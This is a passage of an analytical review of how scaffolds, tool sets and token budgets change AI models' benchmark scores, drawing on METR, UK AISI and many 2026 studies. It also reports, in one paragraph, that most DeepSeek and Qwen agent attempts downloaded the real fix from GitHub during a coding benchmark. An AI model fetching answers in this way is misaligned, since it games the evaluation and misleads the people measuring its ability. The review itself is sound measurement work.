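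A single run can mislead. On a larger set of 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode. That difference was statistically significant, and anyone who had seen only the second run would have reported it as an effect of the scaffold.

In February 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether commercial scaffolds would raise its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR normally uses either a plain ReAct loop or Triframe, in which sub-agents give advice, propose several actions and rate them before each step. It compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which their developers have optimised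 for their own models.

METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold gave a model a longer time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer one in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither scaffold had a clear advantage. GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant. METR raised the token limit for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, in case it needed more tokens than ReAct, but the result barely changed.

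These tests may understate what the commercial scaffolds can do. People mostly use them interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. METR also thinks GPT-5-Codex could plausibly use Codex much better than GPT-5 does. Preliminary measurements suggested that METR had already paired each model with the better of its own scaffolds for that model.

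Smaller experiments mostly give similar results. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each solved one or two fewer of 80 problems in OpenCode than in their developers' scaffolds. In *RefCraft* (2026), GPT-6 Astra outperformed Kimi K3 in all three scaffolds on 32 web-development tasks.

### Faulty interfaces and older models

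Several of the large effects came from removing an identifiable obstacle. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the programmer Can Bölük (writing as _can1357, 2026) changed only the tool that models used to edit files. Sixteen models had to undo small bugs that Bölük had inserted into a web library. In the patch format that Codex uses, the model writes out its changes under strict rules. In Bölük's own format, every line has a short label and the model names the lines to replace. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7% with patches and 68.3% with labelled lines, so its low score had mostly measured how badly it wrote patches.

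A poor connection between scaffold and benchmark can have a similar effect. Liu and Han cite a test in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. In their own experiment, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other scaffolds with one model, Qwen3.8-27B. Some of the model's responses reached a length limit, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, so it was not simply a worse scaffold.

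A scaffold can also help a model work within a small context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept the tools the same and added a package that shortens old tool results and interrupts an agent that keeps repeating itself. With a window of 20,480 tokens, a Qwen model solved 72 of 169 tasks with the package and 43 without it. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the package made almost no difference. The value of a scaffold can therefore depend on other affordances, such as the size of the context window, as well as on the model.

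The null results, by contrast, mostly come from comparisons between scaffolds that already work reasonably well, and with recent models even a very simple scaffold can work that well. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on SWE-bench depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% in the much more elaborate OpenHands. These figures come from different sources, so the tests may have differed in other ways. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average reward by up to 0.267, but this is a difference of only four of the 15 customer-service tasks. The scaffold can still affect newer models' scores, as GPT-5.4's result in CORE-Agent shows.

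### Scores and costs

Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In Dan and colleagues' test, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. On the single programming task in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the same Qwen model finished with about 66,000 tokens in one scaffold and 2.4 million in another.

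Scaffolds add to token use by sending instructions and tool descriptions at every step. Liu and Han found that this text takes up 16,600 tokens per step in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The lighter scaffold does not always use fewer tokens in total, however. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more in mini-SWE-agent, where it took 141 steps, than in Claude Code, where it took 104.

The pattern also appears outside programming. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, reports that the choice of scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a substantial effect on running time. When an operator sets a tight limit on tokens or time, the scaffold that uses more can score lower because it runs out first.

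How much the scaffold changes scores also depends on how strict the grading is. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), one model's average score, which included partial credit, had a standard deviation of only 1.93 points across seven scaffolds. The share of tasks on which it earned full credit varied by 9.12 points.

### Scaffolds that agents tune

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could improve their own results by studying their failures and rewriting their scaffold. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Agents revised a minimal scaffold using 45 tasks, and the researchers selected the best version on 10 others and tested it on 34 new ones. The average score of three models was 63.2% with both the original and the revised scaffold. One model gained 1.2 points, one did not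 change and one lost 1.4 points.

Using the computation for repeated attempts worked better than using it to revise the scaffold. When the agents could not see the tests that would grade them, they averaged 67.4% on the full benchmark with revised scaffolds and 68.2% with the original. Making five separate attempts and having the model choose the best one gave 72.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks these models can solve. Revising the scaffold may still help elsewhere, since the coding agents that Yang, Yang and colleagues tested solved more new tasks after revising theirs.

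The ARC-AGI-3 games gave a very different result. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 when it spent its budget of 2,000 actions improving its play with a fixed scaffold, and 77.5 when it could also rewrite the scaffold as it played. It averaged 59.3 when it could revise only the memory, so the new tools and skills accounted for much of the gain. But the agent fitted each scaffold to one game, and the notes and tools it wrote contained what it had learned about that game. Such a scaffold is hard to count as something the model was given, because the model produced much of it while doing the task.

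### Tools that change with the scaffold

Most comparisons of complete scaffolds also change the tools. In Dan and colleagues' grid, mini-swe-agent had only a shell and stopped any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode had separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and no such time limit. Vats and Golev gave their three scaffolds nearly identical instructions and the same overall time limit, but each kept its own tools and way of retrying. Such a design could produce a null result because two effects cancel out, such as better tools and worse context management.

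Liu and Han changed the tools within one scaffold, removing Claude Code's file-editing tools in one run and its shell in another. Each time, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks. The two kinds of tool are probably close substitutes, since a model with a shell can edit files with commands. This makes it less likely that differences in editing tools have a large hidden effect on strong models' results, though Bölük's results show that the format of an editing tool can matter a great deal for other models.

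Internet access is harder to replace. Liu and Han allowed it in their early runs, and 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the real repair from GitHub. They discarded those runs and blocked the network for every scaffold, as Dan and colleagues did. If only one scaffold had been able to search the web, any lead it had would have come largely from access to the answers. The null results from these two experiments therefore can't show how the scaffolds would compare if only one had internet access.

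## Whether stronger models gain more or less

Tools and scaffolds may make up for a lack of skill, as a calculator does for a model that multiplies badly, in which case stronger models should gain less from them. Tools may also be more useful to a skilled model, just as the machine in the economic example added more to the output of the more skilled worker. A database, for instance, is of little use to a model that writes bad queries, so stronger models should gain more from it. Larger token budgets may also help stronger models more, since newer models tend to gain more from them.

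A test with a plain scaffold will understate the best performance of new models more than that of old ones if the gains from better scaffolds grow as models get stronger, and less if those gains shrink.

### The GAIA experiment

Jason Starace, who reports the results in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the substitution prediction before collecting any data: the choice of scaffold would matter less for frontier models than for weaker ones. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general assistants, which call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. One of the three scaffolds was a plain ReAct loop, and the other two added planning:

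- **Planner-Actor-Rater** has one role that writes a plan, one that acts on it with tools, and one that judges the answer and can ask for more work.
- **Planner-then-executor** has the model write a plan without tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

Five models attempted every question three times in each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The table leaves out runs that hit a particular software defect. "Range" is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds.

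| Model | ReAct, Level 2 | Planner-Actor-Rater, Level 2 | Planner-then-executor, Level 2 | Range, Level 2 | Range, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

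Among the three Claude models, the stronger ones have a smaller range at Level 1, as predicted. This isn't true at Level 2, the harder level, where Opus, the strongest of the three, has the largest range in the experiment. Starace therefore rejects the prediction for Level 2.

Starace also expected Planner-Actor-Rater to beat ReAct at Level 2 only. It clearly beat ReAct there with the Claude models, but its leads with Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. A prediction that planning first would help most with file-reading questions failed, although the test had only 16 such questions.

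The software defect makes the result for Opus less certain. Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the company's own software library could not read, and 314 Claude runs were lost as a result, all in the two scaffolds with a planner. If these runs count as failures, the Level 2 ranges for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus become 20, 10 and 14 points, and Haiku is the most sensitive. But the defect appeared after the software had removed earlier web addresses from the context, which probably happened more often in long runs on hard questions. Leaving out the lost runs may therefore overstate the benefit of planning.

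ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. Opus scored almost the same in those two, so its 28-point range is the gap between ReAct and the others, and may come largely from the search tool. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, Level 2 scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, about 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. This is the shrinking pattern that Starace had predicted, although Gemini's 11-point difference doesn't fit it.

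Starace planned to turn on the models' reasoning mode but left it off to control costs. A separate planning step may help a model less if it already plans while reasoning. Bellam's code-search tools, for instance, helped one small model about half as much when its thinking mode was on.

At Level 2, Haiku did much better with Planner-Actor-Rater than with planner-then-executor, while Gemini did better with planner-then-executor. Of these problems, only the missing reasoning mode could undermine this result. The tools were the same, and Haiku would still have done better with Planner-Actor-Rater even if every planner-then-executor run it lost had succeeded. No change of scale can remove the reversal between the two models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that scaffolds affect models differently, but weak evidence that they matter more to stronger models.

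### Help that stronger models need less

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones. The tasks were questions about what characters in a story believe or want. Each "builder" model could test its scaffold on 195 questions with known answers, and the researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions.

Five builders wrote scaffolds for two target models. On average, the scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 48.8% to 75.0% and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash's from 76.1% to 87.1%. The weaker model gained more with all five builders.

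Qian and colleagues attribute this to headroom, the share of questions a model still gets wrong. Across combinations of builder, target and benchmark, headroom and gain correlated at 0.75. But part of that correlation is built in, because a low starting score increases both headroom and gain. The individual benchmarks are better evidence. On BigToM, both targets started near 50% and gained about 40 points. On MuMA-ToM, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 47% to 71%, while Gemini-3.5-flash fell from 98% to 96%.

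The scaffolds often did the task themselves. In GPT-5.4-mini runs that recorded the source of each answer, about 94% of the BigToM answers came from code or fixed rules. If code supplies the answer, the strength of the target model hardly matters. With a human-designed scaffold for such problems, the two target models scored 93.9% and 94.1%, which almost eliminated a 27-point gap between them.

Bellam's tools supplied information instead of answers, but larger models still gained less from them. The table gives the six Qwen3 models' success rates at finding the code to change, and the log-odds gains calculated from those rates.

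| Model | Basic tools | Full set of tools | Gain (points) | Gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 | 0.12 |

Bellam had registered a prediction that the 1.7B and 4B models would gain more than the 32B model, and they did, by 6.3 points on average. The same happened with three Gemma models, but the largest often failed to submit an answer.

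In a follow-up experiment, Bellam measured how well models used information they had been shown. Before the agent's first step, Bellam inserted a search result with or without the right code. Showing the right code helped the larger models more. By Bellam's estimate, the chance of turning a shown answer into a correct submission was 9% for the 1.7B model, 24% for the 4B model and 40% for the 32B model.

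So the larger model was better at using help but needed it less often. With basic tools, it came across the right code in 63% of its runs, compared with 27% to 37% for small models. The tools also did not make up for a large difference in size. On 1,250 tasks, the 4B model with all the tools was 4.6 points behind the 32B model with only the basic tools.

### Tools that need skill

The best evidence that stronger models gain more comes from *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested four Qwen models on 375 failures in online systems made of many small services. For each failure, the model had to identify the faulty service and the type of failure, out of five possible types.

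At first, all the models could use tools for reading measurements, such as processor load. Luo and colleagues added analysis tools, which detect anomalies and relate measurements to each other, and then diagnosis tools, which rank the likely causes.

| Model | Type correct: reading tools | Type correct: analysis added | Service correct: reading tools | Service correct: analysis added | Service correct: diagnosis also added |
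|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 28.7% | 29.3% | 59.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.4% | 28.3% | 45.2% | 49.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 24.3% | 39.3% | 45.0% | 63.9% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 24.3% | 47.3% | 52.7% | 64.0% | 78.0% |

The analysis tools helped larger models more at naming the failure type, with gains rising from 4.3 points to 23.0. All four models started only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing, so they had equal room to improve. Even with the tools, the two smaller models stayed close to guessing, probably because they could not interpret the evidence. The same tools also affected how well models found the faulty service, but those gains did not follow model size, and the smallest model gained most.

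The diagnosis tools helped three models find the service but lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 13.9 points. That model called the tools in only 0.8% of its runs, so incorrect suggestions from them can't explain the drop. It took more steps and made more invalid calls when given the longer list of tools. Qwen3-32B used the diagnosis tools but discarded nearly a third of their correct suggestions.

A stronger model's lead can grow even when a scaffold doesn't improve its score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 15 retail customer-service tasks once in each of two scaffolds, a standard one and one that put worked examples in the prompt. Sonnet solved 11 tasks in both, while Haiku solved 10 in the standard scaffold and 8 with the examples. Sonnet's lead therefore grew from 0.067 to 0.200, a difference of only two tasks.

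Chance could easily account for this, since Sonnet solved 13 tasks when the researchers reran it in the standard scaffold. The worked examples may also be unreliable, because those for the airline part of the same benchmark overlap with the test questions, though nobody has reported such overlap for the retail part.

### Tools that pass on another model's skill

Earlier studies of web agents disagreed about whether weak or strong models gain more from tools. Lou and colleagues suspect that this is because each study used tools from one source and tested few models. They varied both the model that wrote the tools and the model that used them. Their results on the simulated discussion forum were:

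| Model using the tools | No tools | Tools by GPT-4o | Tools by GPT-5-mini | Tools by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17.5% | 24.6% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 31.6% | 33.3% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 47.4% | 37.7% | 39.5% | 48.2% |

GPT-5-nano gained from every set of tools, and gained more when a stronger model had written them. GPT-5-mini gained only from GPT-5's tools. The individual differences are uncertain, but the pattern fits Lou and colleagues' comparison with distillation. Whether stronger models gain less therefore depends partly on which model wrote the tools. Tools that seem to substitute for skill in weak models may help them because a stronger model wrote the tools.

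Whether stronger models gain more also depends on the form of the help. Lou and colleagues converted some of GPT-4o's tools into written instructions. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with either the tools or no help. They suggest this was because it could follow the useful parts and ignore the rest. GPT-5-nano did not share this advantage. The same knowledge made up for a lack of skill when it came as a program to run, but helped the more skilled model more when it came as text to interpret.

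### Why the results differ

If a tool supplies information, its benefit is roughly the product of three things:

gain ≈ share of tasks where the model lacks the information × share of those where the tool supplies it × chance that the model then uses it

As models improve, the first term usually falls and the last rises, so models of intermediate strength can gain the most. Measured in percentage points, this happened with Bellam's Qwen3 models and with the human-written web tools, which raised GPT-5-nano's score by 12.4 points, GPT-5-mini's by 19.6 and GPT-5's by 13.4.

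The formula does not account for tools or instructions that make a model perform worse. When a model already gets nearly everything right, extra instructions can correct few answers and may spoil some of the many that were right, as they did for Gemini-3.5-flash on MuMA-ToM. A weak model can also do worse if a longer list of tools leads it to make more mistakes.

Whether stronger models gain more depends largely on which part of the work the tool replaces. When Luo and colleagues gave agents only Python and let them write their own analysis, Qwen3-8B found the faulty service 14.8% of the time and Qwen3.7-Plus 85.4%. Replacing Python with the full set of ready-made tools raised Qwen3-8B to 45.7% but lowered Qwen3.7-Plus to 78.0%, because the tools took over analysis that the stronger model could do better itself.

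Task difficulty affects how much a better scaffold can raise a model's score. Opus already solved 83% of the Level 1 GAIA questions with ReAct, so it had little room to improve. Starace suggests that Level 2 may have left strong models more room to improve, or that a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

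### Which findings depend on the scale

If one model starts with a lower score than another and finishes with a higher one, its gain is larger on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. For example, a rise from 24% to 47% includes the whole of a rise from 25% to 28%, so it is the larger gain whatever a percentage point is worth at each level.

The gains in naming the failure type grow with model size, and this pattern passes the test almost exactly because the four models started within a point of each other. The gains in finding the faulty service follow no such order, and that result passes too. The analysis tools raised Qwen3-32B from 45.2% to 49.9%, while a smaller model and a larger one each started lower and ended higher. Both therefore gained more than Qwen3-32B on any scale, so the gains cannot rise or fall steadily with model size.

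With the builder-written scaffolds, neither target's range from starting score to final score contains the other's, but the weaker target gained more on the common scales (26 points against 11, or 1.15 against 0.75 in log-odds). Bellam's 32B model gained least on both scales in the table. Its range also lies inside the 14B model's, but the two models started so close together that this could be due to chance.

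Other comparisons depend on whether they are made in points or log-odds. GPT-5 gained one point more than GPT-5-nano from the human-written web tools, but its log-odds rose less, by 0.55 compared with 0.95. On GAIA Level 2, Opus has the largest range on both scales if the runs that hit the defect are excluded. If those runs count as failures, Haiku has the largest range in points and Gemini has the largest in log-odds.

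## Experiments that vary inference compute

A token budget is one of the easiest affordances to vary, because the tester changes a single number and leaves the model, tools and scaffold unchanged. Token budgets, unlike tools, also have a common unit, so a tester can plot a model's score against its budget. A larger budget lets the model do more work with the tools and permissions it already has.

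### One long attempt or many short ones

An operator can spend extra tokens in series, on one longer attempt, or in parallel, on several separate attempts. In a long attempt at repairing a program, the agent can read more of the code, test a first repair, find that it fails and try another. Separate attempts don't build on each other, so they help mainly when success depends partly on luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

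1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 10%, ten attempts raise the chance to 65%. With p at zero, more attempts don't help.

Dividing a fixed budget among several attempts can reduce p to zero. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a budget of 100 million tokens is split into ten attempts of 10 million each, they will therefore almost certainly all fail, whereas three attempts of about 33 million each might succeed.

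However, long attempts eventually lose their advantage. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents for up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a small space. They compared the agents' best results so far using Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Separate attempts provide a baseline. If each attempt is equally likely to be the best, the odds that the best result from n attempts beats the best from m others are n to m. That is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten always adds 400 points.

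At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, every agent gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase across all the problems combined. On one packing problem, a long session with the model Kimi K2.7 fell behind the baseline after about 38 million tokens. Three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, leads that correspond to about an 82% and an 89% chance of a better result. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent's early choice of approach becomes harder to abandon as its context fills up. The best human contestants on similar problems kept improving for days, although comparing only with the top contestants probably favours people who improved late.

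### What feedback adds

A model that rereads its own program may miss the same mistake twice, but if it runs the program, it learns which test failed and on what input. *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) compared three ways of spending equal token budgets on 15 hard programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Performance levelled off with longer reasoning. It also levelled off with separate attempts, at 87% of the tasks, even though the real tests were used to choose the best attempt. When the model could see the test results and revise its program, it solved all 15 tasks.

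The gap between 87% and 100% is only two tasks, and the feedback came from the same tests that graded the result. A programmer writing something new may not have such tests. To help, the feedback also has to reveal the fault. In Li and Shi's other experiments, a program that checks code without running it did not help with faults that appear only when the code runs. A model that reviewed screenshots of slides made their layout worse, while a tool that measured the position of each element helped repair it.

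Li and Shi explain the plateau by noting that longer reasoning adds no outside information. This can't be the whole explanation, because writing out a long multiplication step by step adds none either, yet it makes a model more likely to get the right answer. Feedback matters most when the model can't tell from its own work whether an answer is correct.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

UK AISI tested larger token budgets in several fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 models and seven benchmarks, although no benchmark covers all 12. Six models attempted the five main benchmarks in the same ReAct loop, with compaction. The results for the two cyber benchmarks came from earlier tests with a similar set-up. Token limits per attempt ranged from 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to 100 million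 on The Last Ones.

On the main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five attempts, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved each answer. In the other five, it reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer earned. HealthBench grades replies to medical questions against criteria written by doctors.

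| Benchmark | Usual published budget (tokens) | Limit in this study | Gain beyond usual budget (points) | Success with one attempt using the whole limit | Success with ten attempts sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
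| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

Where the usual budget is a range, the table gives the gain from the top of that range, which is why the gains on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, look tiny. UK AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. A tester therefore misses a lot by stopping at 1 million tokens but very little by stopping at the top of the usual range.

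On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Ten separate attempts still scored much higher than one because the tester counted only the best answer, which a patient would have to identify for themselves.

The scoring of long attempts has a similar problem. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. In runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The published scores are therefore closer to what a model can produce for someone who can check its answers than to what an ordinary user would get.

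Telling models whether their answers were correct helped most on HLE, where they had no tools. Repeated submissions raised the success rate there by 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, feedback made no statistically clear difference to eventual success, perhaps because the models could run code to check their work.

Large token budgets mattered most on cyber tasks. UK AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its main cyber suite only with budgets above 10 million tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each equal gain took about twice as many additional tokens as the last. On longer simulated attacks, UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% between 10 and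 100 million tokens, with no plateau. An operator could get these gains without special skill by increasing the budget.

### Time horizons at two budgets

UK AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. At the frontier, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A small budget shortens the horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, a task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest tokens.

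The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the 2-hour one because it comes from a fitted curve that probably extends beyond the longest task in the suite. In May 2026, the longest task took experts 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* UK AISI kept the 2.5-million limit at that point to compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate their horizons.

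The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.8 months at the smaller budget, for example, they would double every 3 months at the larger one. But a larger budget doesn't always lengthen time horizons, as METR found when it raised Claude Code's token limit.

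### Whether newer models gain more

UK AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra compute, but the evidence is strong for its cyber suite and mixed elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model's success rate rose per tenfold increase in tokens, from the budget at which it began to solve tasks to the point where its gains levelled off or the test ended. They then correlated this rate with the models' release order. The correlation was 0.94 on the cyber suite, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on HLE and HealthBench. With only six models, a correlation of 0.60 or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

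Newer models reached higher scores at the largest budgets on every benchmark in this analysis except HealthBench, where release date made little difference. The gains came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less consistently from using fewer tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time. But it finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, and a plateau for models from every period.

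Results also depend on how an operator spends the tokens. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from dividing a budget among ten attempts. On FrontierMath, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. These models can do more with a single long attempt, so starting again helps them less.

### Learning to use a budget

Models differ greatly in how much they achieve per token. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents lay out analogue circuits, GPT-6 Astra averaged a score of 0.748 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 averaged 0.478 using 34.5 million.

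Training can change this ability. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason under a tight token limit, giving no reward for answers that the limit cut off. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's share of correct answers to 60 competition mathematics problems, before and after training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Token budget in the test | Before training | After training |
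|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Before training, the model usually ran out of tokens at the smaller budgets before it gave an answer. After training, it finished in about 6,000 tokens on average, even when it could use 64,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried to make a version trained under a 4,000-token limit write more by removing its final answer and prompting it to continue up to four times. Its mathematics score with a 64,000-token budget did not improve.

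The ranking of the two versions reverses between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and similar reversals occurred in all 18 main mathematics training runs, which covered three models. Because of the reversal, these scores cannot be split into one number for the model and one for the budget.

### An examination with a time limit

If an affordance is something an operator sets, pays for and can change, then a token budget is clearly one. In UK AISI's cyber tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average. A token budget is like the time limit in an exam. An examination board can give candidates three hours for a mathematics paper instead of one, pay for the hall and go back to one hour the next year. Time is therefore a condition of the exam, just like permission to use a calculator.

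A calculator does some of an exam candidate's work, whereas extra time only lets the candidate do more of it. Two more hours would barely help someone who has never learned algebra. If a candidate solves a problem in the third hour, most people would conclude that the candidate was able to solve it all along and that a one-hour exam would not have shown this. The same reasoning applies to a model that solves a task after 30 million tokens, because its own weights produced every step it wrote. So although the token budget is an affordance, what the model achieves with it is evidence of its capability.

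Speed can also be part of the ability an exam is meant to test. An interpreter at a live debate has to translate each sentence before the next one, and a perfect translation an hour later is no use. For a task like this, a low score with a small compute budget is a correct measurement of capability.

The comparison with extra time in an exam works less well for parallel attempts and feedback. A tester who picks the best of ten attempts, or tells the model after each submission whether it is right, is supplying knowledge of the right answer. That knowledge is a separate affordance from the tokens, so part of the gain from a larger budget may come from the checking.

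With perfect checking and no limit on tokens, even blind guessing succeeds. A program that tries every four-digit code will find the right one within 10,000 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from HLE because a model could guess one option after another until it got the right answer. If capability meant what a model could do with any amount of compute, nearly every system would be capable of any task whose answer can be checked. Defining capability to include any hypothetical tool has the same fault.

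### Capability as a curve

UK AISI proposes that testers report capability as a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score. Brown makes the same case in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, and argues that AI developers' safety frameworks should also account for realistic high-compute use. Such a curve treats capability as a function of one affordance, compute, which testers can measure on a scale. Readers who know their compute budget can look up the score for it and see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. If it was, the last score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

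A curve doesn't always show which of two models is more capable. METR (2026) lists several ways to reduce a curve to one number, including the score at a fixed cost and the cost of reaching a fixed score. These measures give conflicting answers for the two versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The trained version has the higher score at 8,000 tokens and the original at 64,000. The trained version needs fewer tokens to reach 50%, but only the original reaches 70%. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent. It is useful for deciding whether to hire a person or use an agent, but it depends on human skill and wages as well as on the model.

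One number per model would be enough if all the curves had the same shape and better models simply needed fewer tokens. The score would then be

P(m, B) = S( f(m) + log B )

Here B is the budget and S is an increasing function that is the same for every model. This is a special case of additive separability, with log B as the contribution of the budget. The evidence is against it. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models levelled off while newer ones generally kept improving. A small gain might be measured as a plateau, but that can't explain the reversal in the Qwen scores.

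Each curve also depends on the scaffold, tools, feedback and scoring rule. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines the curve for a model together with a procedure for spending the budget, so the same model has one curve for a single long attempt and another for ten short ones. The measurement method can matter too. McFadyen and colleagues calculated scores at small budgets by checking which long runs had already succeeded within those budgets. METR points out that this matches a separate small-budget test only if the model behaves the same way whatever budget it expects. An exam candidate who expects three hours may start with a hard question that they would skip in a one-hour exam.

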